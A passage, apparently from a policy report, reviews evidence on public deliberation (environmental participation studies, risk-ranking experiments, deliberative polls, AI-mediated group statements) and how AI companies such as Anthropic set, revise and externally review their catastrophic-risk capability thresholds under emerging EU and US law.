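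In the most recent analysis, *Does participatory governance help address long-term environmental problems?*, Rose, Newig and Jager (2025) split 303 of the cases into 172 with shorter-term problems, which people can reverse fairly quickly, and 131 with problems that last for decades, such as nuclear waste or the loss of a habitat. For the shorter-term problems, participation by environmental interests was associated with stronger decisions, and participation by business interests with weaker ones. For the long-term problems, neither made a detectable difference, and the quality of the discussion mattered most. A case one standard deviation higher on deliberation scored about half a point higher on the nine-point scale.

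The estimated effect of deliberation was larger for long-term problems (0.53 points, standard error 0.18) than for others (0.20 points, standard error 0.10). This is encouraging for AI, where some of the feared harms would be irreversible. But the difference between the two estimates is less certain than either estimate alone, since a gap of that size could arise by chance roughly one time in ten.

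In the same study, agencies that chose their process mainly to achieve environmental benefits made stronger decisions in every version of the analysis. Part of the apparent effect of participation may therefore reflect differences between agencies that were willing to hold a participatory process and those that were not. The researchers allowed for this statistically, but an AI company that convenes a serious public process is also likely to differ in other ways from one that does not.

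There is less evidence about what happened after the decisions. Rose and colleagues scored what each decision would probably achieve, without knowing whether it was carried out. In a separate study of planning around the Great Lakes, Beierle and David Konisky found no consistent link between good participation and implementation. Another researcher who examined some of the same plans concluded that the planning process had little to do with what got done.

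### Whether negotiation saved time and lawsuits

None of these studies had a proper comparison group of similar decisions made without participation. Cary Coglianese's *Assessing Consensus* (1997) came closest, for negotiated rulemaking. Advocates of that procedure had promised faster rules and fewer lawsuits, both of which researchers can count. They often claimed that four out of five EPA rules ended up in court.

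Coglianese checked the claim against court records and found it wrong. About a quarter of EPA's significant rules had led to a lawsuit, compared with half of the dozen negotiated rules the agency had completed. The negotiated rules also saved almost no time, taking a little under three years on average compared with about three for ordinary rules. According to Beierle's summary of the study, agencies and parties often reopened the agreements after further controversy.

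Philip Harter, a lawyer whose work in the early 1980s did much to launch the procedure, disputed Coglianese's counting in *Assessing the Assessors* (2000). He argued that some of the slow proceedings had stalled for reasons unrelated to the negotiation or had never produced a full agreement, and that some lawsuits were minor, ended in settlement, or concerned points the negotiators had not decided. By his count, negotiation had saved a good deal of time and protected agreements from serious challenge. Coglianese answered that ordinary rules also stall for unrelated reasons and attract minor lawsuits, so a fair comparison must either include or exclude such cases on both sides.

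The drinking water rule shows how much the results depend on how cases are counted. Coglianese's method classes it as litigated because the chlorine industry sued successfully, but the limits the negotiators had agreed on survived, which is the outcome Harter cared about.

Coglianese is more convincing on speed and the number of lawsuits because he counted both groups the same way. His finding is stronger still because agencies are supposed to choose disputes for negotiation that look likely to end in agreement. But a dozen rules is a small sample, and neither man measured whether the negotiated rules were better. The main evidence on quality is again opinion. Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin interviewed people who had worked on negotiated and ordinary EPA rules, and reported in 2000 that participants in the negotiations rated both the process and the result more highly.

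Negotiating AI thresholds is therefore justified only if it produces better or more widely accepted limits. Three years would be far too long to wait for a first limit anyway, because companies release new models every few months.

### Why the averages may mislead

The case surveys can only include disputes that somebody wrote up. Beierle tried to find out whether this inflated the results. He marked 118 cases as potentially biased, either because the author had picked them to illustrate success or failure or because the author had been involved. Of those with a score, 73 per cent rated high for the decision, against 68 per cent of the unmarked cases, a difference that could easily be chance. The check is useful but limited because it compares published cases only with each other, so it cannot show the effect of leaving out processes that collapsed quietly and were never studied. Newig and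 colleagues sampled at random, but also from published cases, and they acknowledge that these may not represent environmental decisions in general.

Coders also rely on each author's account of the dispute. An author who liked the outcome may describe the discussion as reasoned and the participants as cooperative. The coder will then record a link between good discussion and good outcomes that exists mainly in the write-up. Newig and colleagues raise this problem, known as a halo effect, for the trust and cooperation data in their own study. They think the effect is small because most authors assessed the text of the agreement themselves.

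Agencies also do not choose at random which cases to open to participation. Participation will look less effective than it is if they open the process mainly when a dispute is already bitter, and more effective if they do so mainly when agreement seems within reach. Newig and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by scoring how sharply values conflicted in each case. After adjusting for this, they found that more power for participants was still associated with stronger decisions. They could not adjust for everything that makes a dispute hard, such as the money at stake.

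Few of the cases resemble setting a national limit. More than 80 per cent of the American cases concerned a single site or area, and only 5 per cent, about a dozen, concerned regulations or standards. In the Leuphana data, 95 per cent of cases were regional or smaller in scale. Much of the measured benefit of participation may therefore come from local knowledge, which has little equivalent for AI models.

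### Evidence on analysis and deliberation together

These studies mostly compare more participation with less. Their results support the general claim that decisions tend to be better regarded and somewhat more protective when people are involved intensively and have influence. None of the published analyses isolates the effect of the repeated exchange between analysis and deliberation that *Understanding Risk* proposed.

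The nearest approach is the 2019 study by Newig and colleagues. They scored whether organisers used structured methods for drawing out and combining knowledge, such as interviews, joint modelling and professional facilitation. They then looked for three kinds of learning: reasoned exchange during the process, new skills and understanding among participants, and new knowledge or ideas in the decision itself. Structured methods were associated with all three and were the strongest predictor of whether knowledge reached the decision. More communication was associated with less new knowledge in the decision once they had allowed for other factors.

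The findings so far fit the analytic-deliberative idea well. Cases with more learning also had stronger environmental decisions, but this link disappeared after the researchers allowed for features such as trust, cooperation and the power given to participants. The 2025 analysis likewise found no separate benefit from facilitation and methods for integrating knowledge, even for long-term problems.

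There are two reasons not to read this as a failure. First, structured methods seem to work partly by improving deliberation, so an analysis that holds deliberation constant will hide this contribution. Second, people who understand a risk better may conclude that the existing limit is strict enough, and an AI panel might reasonably do the same. However, Beierle's figures suggest that expertise alone is not enough. The correlation between a process's technical resources and the quality of its decision was only 0.22, and in several cases well-informed participants changed little because the process gave them no real part in the decision.

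A direct test would give every group the same problem and vary only the method, with some groups receiving the analysis once and others able to question it and send it back. Researchers can do this in a laboratory, but environmental agencies cannot repeat a real dispute with a different method.

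## Experiments on groups that deliberate about risk

Laboratory studies can also show whether separate groups given the same evidence reach similar answers. This matters because a risk threshold would mean little if another panel would have set a different one.

### Ranking the risks of an imaginary school

In the 1990s a team at Carnegie Mellon University began to develop a standard way for lay people to rank risks. American agencies had run many ranking exercises, but each had described its risks differently, and nobody had checked whether the results could be reproduced. *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* (Florig, Morgan and colleagues, 2001) describes the team's method. Experts decide which risks to compare and which features matter, such as yearly deaths or how well scientists understand the danger. They write a summary sheet on each risk in a fixed format, so that readers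 can compare risks feature by feature. To test the method, the team created a fictional middle school with 22 health and safety risks.

Participants read the sheets and rank the risks by overall concern. They also rank the features by importance, and the researchers work out the risk ranking that these priorities imply. Someone who claims to care most about deaths but ranks a rarely fatal risk first will see that the two rankings conflict, and can decide which to change. Groups discuss the risks and produce a joint ranking. Each member then gives a final ranking, which can differ from the group's.

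*A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (Morgan, DeKay and colleagues, 2001) reports a test of the method on 218 risk managers. The two kinds of ranking matched reasonably well, for individuals and for groups. Different groups also ranked the risks similarly, even when they disagreed about which features mattered most. Participants rated their satisfaction with the group's ranking at 4.76 on a scale from 0 to 6. Consistency between the two kinds of ranking and agreement between groups were both lower for a set of risks labelled "high-variance". Risk managers may also find such an exercise easier than a random sample of citizens would.

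In 2012, 26 members of the public used the method on ten threats to the United States, including pandemic flu, hurricanes, cyberattacks and a terrorist nuclear bomb. They met in three groups for five to six hours. Agreement rose in every group, as it had among the risk managers, although the second group's small rise could have been due to chance. In the table, a correlation of 1 means two people put the risks in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated.

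| Participants | Average correlation between members' first rankings | Average correlation between their final rankings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk managers, school risks | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Public, first group | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| Public, second group | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Public, third group | 0.15 | 0.54 |

The groups broadly agreed with one another about the familiar hazards. They ranked pandemic flu first, second and first, but the nuclear bomb third, first and sixth. Members disagreed about how likely a nuclear attack was, with some arguing that only a state had ever used nuclear weapons and others that weapons always spread in the end. They could not settle the question from the sheets, because the estimates for nuclear terrorism had the widest range of any hazard. Catastrophic misuse of AI resembles the nuclear case much more than the flu, since it also involves a deliberate attacker and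 has no record of past events.

Growing agreement within a group may come from learning or from conformity. Among the risk managers, a person's final ranking followed the group's ranking more than twice as closely as it followed their own first ranking, and the public showed a similar pattern. The researchers who ran the 2012 exercise thought learning was the better explanation, because participants had arrived knowing little about most of the hazards and discussion did not pull their rankings away from the data on deaths and damage. However, everyone had read the same sheets, so the agreement shows that people respond alike to the same information, not that the information was right or that other sheets would have produced the same order.

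*Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations*, a RAND publication, compares a deliberative risk-ranking method with a nationally representative survey about the same kind of threats. The deliberative method produced better-informed rankings with less evidence of bias. This supports combining information sheets, repeated ranking and discussion over relying on quick survey answers, but the comparison does not separate out the effect of discussion.

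The sheets in the package are also "very labor intensive" to write, as Morgan, DeKay and Fischbeck noted in their *2000 Progress Report* to EPA. They argued that officials need more than a ranking, and proposed giving them a "thick description" of where participants agreed and disagreed and which risks are likely to cause trouble.

### Starting from values

The Carnegie Mellon participants received a finished list of features to weigh. Arvai, Gregory and McDaniels instead tested the effect of starting the discussion with what people want to protect. In *Testing a Structured Decision Approach* (2001), they ran 14 workshops of 7 to 10 people on managing the harm that hydroelectric dams do to salmon rivers.

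Six groups had an ordinary risk communication workshop, which started from the available options. The other eight used value-focused thinking, in which people first work out their objectives and then judge the options by how well they serve them. This forces them to face trade-offs, such as how much electricity they would give up for a given number of fish. Arvai and colleagues expected this approach to produce more thoughtful and better-informed choices, and to leave people more comfortable and satisfied with them, and the results supported these expectations.

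This is one of the few tests that changed the structure of the discussion while keeping the topic the same, which the surveys of environmental cases could not do. With only 14 groups, it can detect large differences but not small ones. Its measure is also open to question. In *Evaluating the Quality of Structured Environmental Management Decisions*, Wilson and Arvai (2006) pointed out that the case for structured methods rested largely on participants' reports about their own decisions, and they set out to compare such reports with participants' actual choices. The distinction matters for AI because a company could truthfully announce that a panel was highly satisfied with its limit even if the limit contradicted the panel's priorities.

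Most organisers of a discussion about an AI threshold would probably start from the options, presenting a draft limit, perhaps with a stricter and a laxer alternative, and asking people which one they preferred. Starting from values would mean first asking people what they hoped to gain from the model and which harms they could not accept, and only then asking how each limit would affect those aims.

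### When discussion makes people more extreme

Cass Sunstein, whose doubts about public judgement of small risks came up in the debate over the 1996 report, has also studied what goes wrong in groups. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie brought together 63 citizens of Colorado. Some groups came from mostly liberal Boulder and others from mostly conservative Colorado Springs. Each group discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples.

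The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative, so the two cities moved further apart. Psychologists call this group polarization. One explanation is that members of a like-minded group hear mostly arguments for the side they already favour. Another is that people seek approval and avoid disagreeing with those around them.

Deliberative polling tries to prevent both. James Fishkin, the political scientist who devised it, and his colleagues recruit a random sample of the public and divide it at random into small groups. Participants receive balanced briefing materials beforehand, then alternate between moderated discussions and questioning a panel of experts. They record their views anonymously at the start and the end. Luskin, Sood and colleagues, including Fishkin, pooled 21 of these polls from several countries in *Deliberative Distortions?*.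 The polls had 5,736 participants in 372 groups. Each group discussed several issues, which gave 2,601 group-issue pairs.

A group counted as polarized on an issue if its average view moved towards the extreme it was already nearer to. This happened in 45 per cent of the combinations of group and issue. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average group moved 0.022 towards the middle. Individual participants did change their opinions, by about a fifth of the scale on average. The groups did not regularly drift towards the views of men or of their richer and better-educated members. Members' views converged in about 60 per cent of the combinations, but only a little.

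The two findings are compatible because Schkade and colleagues studied groups whose members already agreed. The Colorado result is a good reason not to leave a threshold to a company's own staff or to a circle of safety advocates, but it is much weaker evidence against a mixed panel.

Luskin and colleagues credit three other features of their design. Organisers do not ask the groups for a collective decision, they discourage any show of hands before the end, and they choose participants and assign them to groups at random. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers acknowledge there is little systematic evidence on the effect of each feature alone. The polls differ from the Colorado experiment in all these respects at once, and Fishkin has an obvious interest in the success of his method.

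This design depends heavily on balanced briefing materials. According to Colorado Politics (2026), the share of Republicans in one deliberative event who wanted to force undocumented immigrants to return home fell from 79 to 40 per cent. Many had worried that immigrants paid no taxes and committed crimes, and the discussions presented evidence that they pay substantial taxes and have low crime rates. A briefing without those facts would presumably have moved people much less, even if everything in it was true. Whoever writes the briefing therefore has considerable influence over the result, and selecting participants at random does not reduce it.

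### One evening on AI and extinction

An event at Harvard in March 2026 shows how much an audience's views can change when one side supplies most of the material. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had gathered beforehand. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), by Kestin and Soares, reports the results of identical surveys taken before and after the event.

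The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, if companies proceed largely unimpeded. Respondents chose one of seven probability ranges. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 answered both surveys. The median answer moved from 40–60 per cent to 60–80 per cent.

The wide ranges make the shift look larger than it was, because the median can jump 20 points when a few people near the middle change their answer. Fifty-four of the 89 people gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

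The size of the shift depended heavily on how much people already knew about the subject, by their own account.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The experts' fall comes from only two people and may mean nothing. The pattern among the others is more informative because people at every level of familiarity began with similar estimates. Newcomers also gained the most confidence, 0.8 points on a five-point scale, after about an hour. Kestin and Soares interpret the rise in confidence as a sign that people really updated their beliefs, but it could equally mean that hearing a subject explained well makes people feel they understand it.

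The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its median before the talk was ten times the 5 per cent that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Some people may have felt obliged to report more concern after the talk, although the survey was anonymous. No second audience heard a different speaker, so the study cannot separate the effect of Soares's arguments from that of spending an evening on the subject. The two men who ran the event also measured its effect. The audience spent most of the time listening, so this was not deliberation in the sense of the 1996 report.

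Even so, it resembles the part of a citizens' panel in which experts give evidence. Most members of a randomly chosen panel would know little about AI risk, and people who knew little changed their views most. A reassuring speaker from an AI company might have changed their views just as much in the other direction. Nobody tested that, but panel organizers would be unwise to assume it couldn't happen.

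### Group statements written by a machine

Even a panel with balanced evidence needs someone to turn its discussion into a text. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues, led from Google DeepMind, gave this job to a language model system called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher of public debate. Members of a group each write an opinion on a question. One model drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how strongly the members would endorse each draft. The members then criticise the statement they receive, and the system revises it.

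In experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, participants preferred statements written by an AI mediator to those written by human mediators in 56 per cent of cases. According to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, people found the AI statements clearer and better at presenting the majority's position, but not significantly different in how well they presented the minority's. Groups were less divided after the mediated discussion, while groups whose members only read one another's opinions were not. This comparison is stronger evidence than a survey before and after a single event, because the unmediated groups show the effect of sharing opinions alone.

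A preference of 56 to 44 is modest, and people can like a statement because it avoids the point they disagree on. Suppose half a panel wants a limit of 1 in 10,000 and the other half wants 1 in a million. A system that searches for wording everyone will endorse might produce a sentence about keeping the risk "very low", which would be too vague for a regulator to apply.

Later work has complicated the result. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), an essay co-written by Tessler, notes that the first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones gave the minority too much weight. People still approved of the revised statements more. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation itself. On this reading, Habermas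 never held that discussion should aim at consensus. The 1996 committee raised a similar worry when it warned against "false consensus".

Other critics worry about what participants lose. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deliberative Muscles & AI* that people develop the capacity for shared judgement by working out a conclusion together. Practitioners say that presenting an AI summary to a group as "what you said" puts a "layer of plastic wrap" between the group and its own words. The researchers prefer first drafts that a facilitator has checked and the group then rewrites. The savings may also be smaller than they look, because participants still have to read, write and come back, as *Habermolt* (2026) points out.

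*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes an experiment in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI was to facilitate it, and AI sceptics were especially reluctant. Using an AI facilitator for a panel on AI thresholds could therefore drive away the people most worried about the technology, leaving a panel that looked representative by age and region but leaned towards a lenient limit. If the facilitator were also the product of a company whose threshold was under discussion, critics would have a strong argument against the panel.

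### Asking a panel for a number

None of these groups had to set a limit on a catastrophic risk. The Carnegie Mellon groups came closest, but they compared risks with one another, which is easier than deciding how much of one risk is too much. Their experience suggests that a panel could make its limit less arbitrary by working it out in two ways, as they did with their rankings. Members might first name a yearly probability they would accept, with familiar risks of about the same size listed for comparison. They might then choose between pairs of concrete outcomes, such as earlier access to a medical AI model with a higher risk of misuse or later access with a lower one. If a member's choices implied a limit a hundred times higher than the one they had named, they could reconsider both.

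The estimate of a risk should also be kept separate from the limit on it. The 2012 groups split over nuclear terrorism because they disagreed about its probability, and the Harvard audience changed its mind about a probability. A panel that sets a risk threshold has to decide how much danger would be too much, which it can do without knowing how dangerous today's models are. Analysts can then compare their estimates with that limit. This separation will be hard to maintain in practice, since people who have just heard that extinction is likely will probably want a stricter limit on everything.

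Deliberative polls are designed to avoid ending in a vote or an agreed figure. It would be better for members of a threshold panel, too, to discuss the reasons together and then write down their limits privately. The organiser would publish all the answers with the main arguments behind them, as in a "thick description". An official would learn more from seeing that most limits fall between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, and that a few members refuse any risk at all, than from a single median.

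Organisers influence a group mostly through decisions they make before anyone speaks. They choose the list of harms, the wording of the briefing sheets, the experts, and the examples that make a number look large or small. Balanced materials help only if someone other than the organiser judges whether they are balanced. The parties to the Alaskan tanker study dealt with a similar problem by controlling the analysis jointly, and AI companies and their critics could likewise approve the briefing together.

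An organiser can also measure how much the briefing affects the limit a panel chooses. Several panels drawn from the same population could work in parallel, some with briefing sheets by the developer's experts and others with sheets by its critics. If panels with the same sheets chose similar limits, their answers would be stable. If the limits differed tenfold between the two sets of sheets, they would depend mostly on who wrote the briefing, and the official should know that before adopting one.

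## How AI companies set and change their thresholds

Employees of AI companies draft the thresholds, executives and directors approve them, and outsiders mostly comment after a new version is published. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published an unusually full record of this process. It released five versions of its policy between February and July 2026 and logged its reasons for the changes, so outsiders can follow how it sets thresholds, changes them and decides that it has crossed one.

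### Four companies' policies

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of the few hundred specialists whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons. The third concerns AI systems that people rely on so heavily that the systems could commit serious sabotage. The fourth concerns AI that automates research or greatly speeds it up.

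OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 and Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 also rely mainly on capability thresholds. Companies revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each version, and these three may no longer be in force.

| Policy | What the thresholds describe | How the company justifies them | Who decides inside the company | What outsiders do |
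| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Abilities such as helping people with basic training make a catastrophic weapon | Descriptions of how each harm could happen | The board approves changes after consulting a group of trustees | Trustees approve outside reviewers, who comment on risk reports |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High": makes existing routes to severe harm easier. "Critical": opens new ones | A threat model for each area of risk | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group and under a board committee's oversight | Experts and testers advise when the company asks |
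| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The least ability a model would need to play a part in severe harm | Analysis of the routes to harm | Internal safety councils | The company aims to inform governments of serious unmitigated risks |
| Meta, February 2025 | "High": significant help with a listed catastrophe. "Critical": the model alone makes it possible | Catastrophic scenarios | Senior managers | Experts help to work out the scenarios |

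All four companies justify their thresholds by describing how a harm could occur, but none states what probability of harm it would accept. OpenAI comes closest, since it defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This definition covers the severity part of the risk threshold that Koessler and colleagues proposed, but not the likelihood.

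Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen different thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's is progress at twice the normal rate. OpenAI's "Critical" level is a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The consequences also differ, since OpenAI said it would halt development at "Critical" until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it also has a lower "High" level. Neither company derives its factor from an amount of risk, so an outsider cannot tell whether either factor is cautious or reckless.

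### From a trigger to a plan

Until 2026, Anthropic's thresholds could trigger a pause. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the original 2023 policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic now lists two sets of safeguards beside each threshold. It plans to adopt one set whatever other companies do, and it recommends a stricter set to the whole industry but will not promise to follow it alone.

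Anthropic says it eased its safety restrictions because of competition. It argues that if one developer stops while others with weaker safeguards continue, the less careful developers set the pace and the world may end up less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told *Time* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In its own announcement, Anthropic (2026) stressed transparency and accountability, and the new version of its policy added regular risk reports.

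Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations, and both depend on its rivals. In the first, it has or will soon have a model past the AI research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will follow soon. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model is safe, and Anthropic's own safeguards have fallen behind theirs. Neither covers the situation in which several companies are close together and some have weak safeguards, which is at least as likely as either. In that situation, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. The new policy is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise at Seoul not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

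### Anthropic's trustees and outside reviewers

Changes to Anthropic's policy are proposed by the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, an employee who runs the policy day to day. The board approves the changes but must first consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. The trustees cannot veto the changes.

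They have more power over the risk reports, in which Anthropic assesses its models every three to six months. Since April 2026 they have been able to request an outside review of all or part of a report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. Reviewers must understand how tests of dangerous capabilities can mislead, and neither they nor their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers read the report with almost no redactions. Anthropic asks them to publish within 30 days their view of its reasoning, conclusions and the passages it has withheld from the public.

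Anthropic must get an outside review of a report only if the report covers a model past the AI research threshold and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic itself determines whether a model has passed the threshold, and its chief executive, responsible scaling officer, board and trustees can each declare that the public version omits too much.

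The reviewers also receive reports late. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer approve a report, together with any plans to release or develop models that follow from it, and then pass it to the board and the trustees. Reviewers receive it within a week of that, so if they find a flaw, the executives have already made their decision. The residents of East Liverpool were in much the same position when EPA began its full study of an incinerator that was nearly finished. Anthropic says it will work towards having reviews completed before the board sees a report. It already requires the board and trustees to approve a report explicitly if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway.

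### How an outside group graded the policies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the policies of 12 developers in December 2025 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how to manage AI risks. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that combined the best practice of all 12 would have scored 54 per cent, which means much of the shortfall cannot be explained by the field being new.

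Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance, meaning the greatest likelihood and severity of harm that it will accept. They mostly used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company's choice of safeguards implies a tolerance even when it states none, but outsiders then have no figure to dispute and cannot tell if the company later relaxes its standard. The graders found several revisions that had made commitments weaker or vaguer, often without a published reason. They also found several companies that measured their risk against competitors', which could let standards gradually fall across the industry.

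Oversight was weak too. Only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in any detail, and seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

The grades should be treated with some caution. Siméon Campos, one of the graders, had also led the work that proposed the risk management scheme used for the grading, so a company that manages risk well under a different scheme would score badly. The graders scored what companies had written, which may be better or worse than what they do, and gave more credit for having a commitment than for its quality. Anthropic's 34 per cent is for a policy it replaced two months later. The finding on risk tolerance is the least affected by these problems, since anyone can check whether a document contains a number.

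### What the law adds

Lawmakers have mostly built on the companies' policies. According to GovAI, these policies served as a foundation for the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

The European rules require the most of developers. Developers of the largest general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and Meta declined. A signatory must set and justify acceptance criteria for each systemic risk, normally as measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also apply a safety margin that allows for tests that underestimate the model's capabilities, later improvements to the model and safeguards that work less well than planned. If it judges a risk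 unacceptable, it may not go ahead without first addressing the risk. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them with fines from August 2026.

The company still picks the criteria and the width of the margin, but it has to defend them to the EU's AI Office, a public body that can question its choices. Signatories may find it difficult to decide how wide the margin should be. Anthropic's 2023 policy required a sixfold buffer, measured in effective compute, between the models it had tested and the next threshold. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024, saying that nobody could yet predict with confidence how large such a buffer should be.

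The American laws concern disclosure. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that covers their thresholds and how they assess them, including for models they use only internally. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident, but it sets no limit on how likely such an event may be. A developer that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is not yet clear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January 2027.

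In California, each developer writes the rule that the state enforces against it. Having to publish the rule makes it harder for a developer to weaken a threshold quietly. But the fine for breaking a commitment gives developers a reason to write vague ones, which are harder to break.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

AI that does AI research could bring on every other danger sooner, perhaps faster than a company can assess it. Anthropic added a threshold for this in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025, one for AI that could do the work of an entry-level researcher and one for AI that dramatically accelerated progress. By February 2026, the company was finding it harder to rule out that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had crossed the lower level. Anthropic (2026) stated in its log of policy changes that the model had not crossed it, but that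 ruling this out depended on judgements "more subjective than we would like".

Version 3.0 replaced the two levels with a test of whether AI could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. In April, Anthropic said it meant the first.

The difference is large. In the company's own example, computing power for training grows threefold in a normal year and better algorithms make each unit three times as effective, so effective compute grows 9-fold. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for 81-fold growth. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much more productive researchers would have to be to achieve this. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have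 to provide the remaining 27-fold growth, or three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Algorithmic progress depends on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress speeds up only by the square root of the speed-up in labour, so labour has to become about nine times as productive. Cotra puts the range at four to nine times and thinks about ten is more likely once the easy ideas have gone. On the same simple assumptions, researchers who were twice as productive would raise the overall rate of progress by about a fifth.

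Anthropic reworded the threshold again on 8 July. Staff had asked what would happen if AI tools were making progress much faster than it would otherwise be, while other factors slowed it down, so that the overall rate stayed flat. The company decided that this would not count, because a steady trend gives no reason to expect runaway improvement, which is what the threshold is meant to catch. It admitted that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". In the present wording, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost. The threshold is also met if all of the following hold:

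- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice both the rate it would otherwise predict and the fastest rate it has sustained, over at least three generations of models, without much help from AI.
- It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

The July decision makes sense if runaway progress is the only worry. Someone more concerned about dependence on AI might have chosen differently, since a company in the flat scenario would rely on AI for much of its progress and could accelerate sharply once the other factors recovered. Choosing between these concerns is a value judgement about which mistake is worse, and Anthropic made it internally, one week before the date its next measurement would cover.

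### The reviews by METR

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, had already reviewed Anthropic's first risk report, from February 2026. In that report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed, but only because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests, and judged the evidence in the report inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey about how people used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had addressed full automation but not the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before then, which is the part of the threshold that later mattered.

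Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, listed the reworded threshold among the changes since February. The company again rated the risk from automated research as low. According to one blogger's summary, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic was less confident in this rating than before, because its models now did so well on its best task-based tests that the tests were no longer informative. That left indirect evidence about the pace of research. Anthropic's report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling.

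The private report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration there was just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private report's numbers that one of the early indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

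The public sentence was accurate, but the gap between 1.97 and 2 is far too small for anyone to measure. In Anthropic's example, an acceleration of 1.97 means that effective compute grows 76-fold in a year, compared with 81-fold at the threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR later estimated the acceleration at about 2, with a range from 1.3 to 3. That range corresponds to annual growth of anywhere from 17-fold to 729-fold. With uncertainty this wide, a company can't say with much confidence whether it is below or above the threshold, so it has to act well below the threshold if it wants to avoid crossing it unawares.

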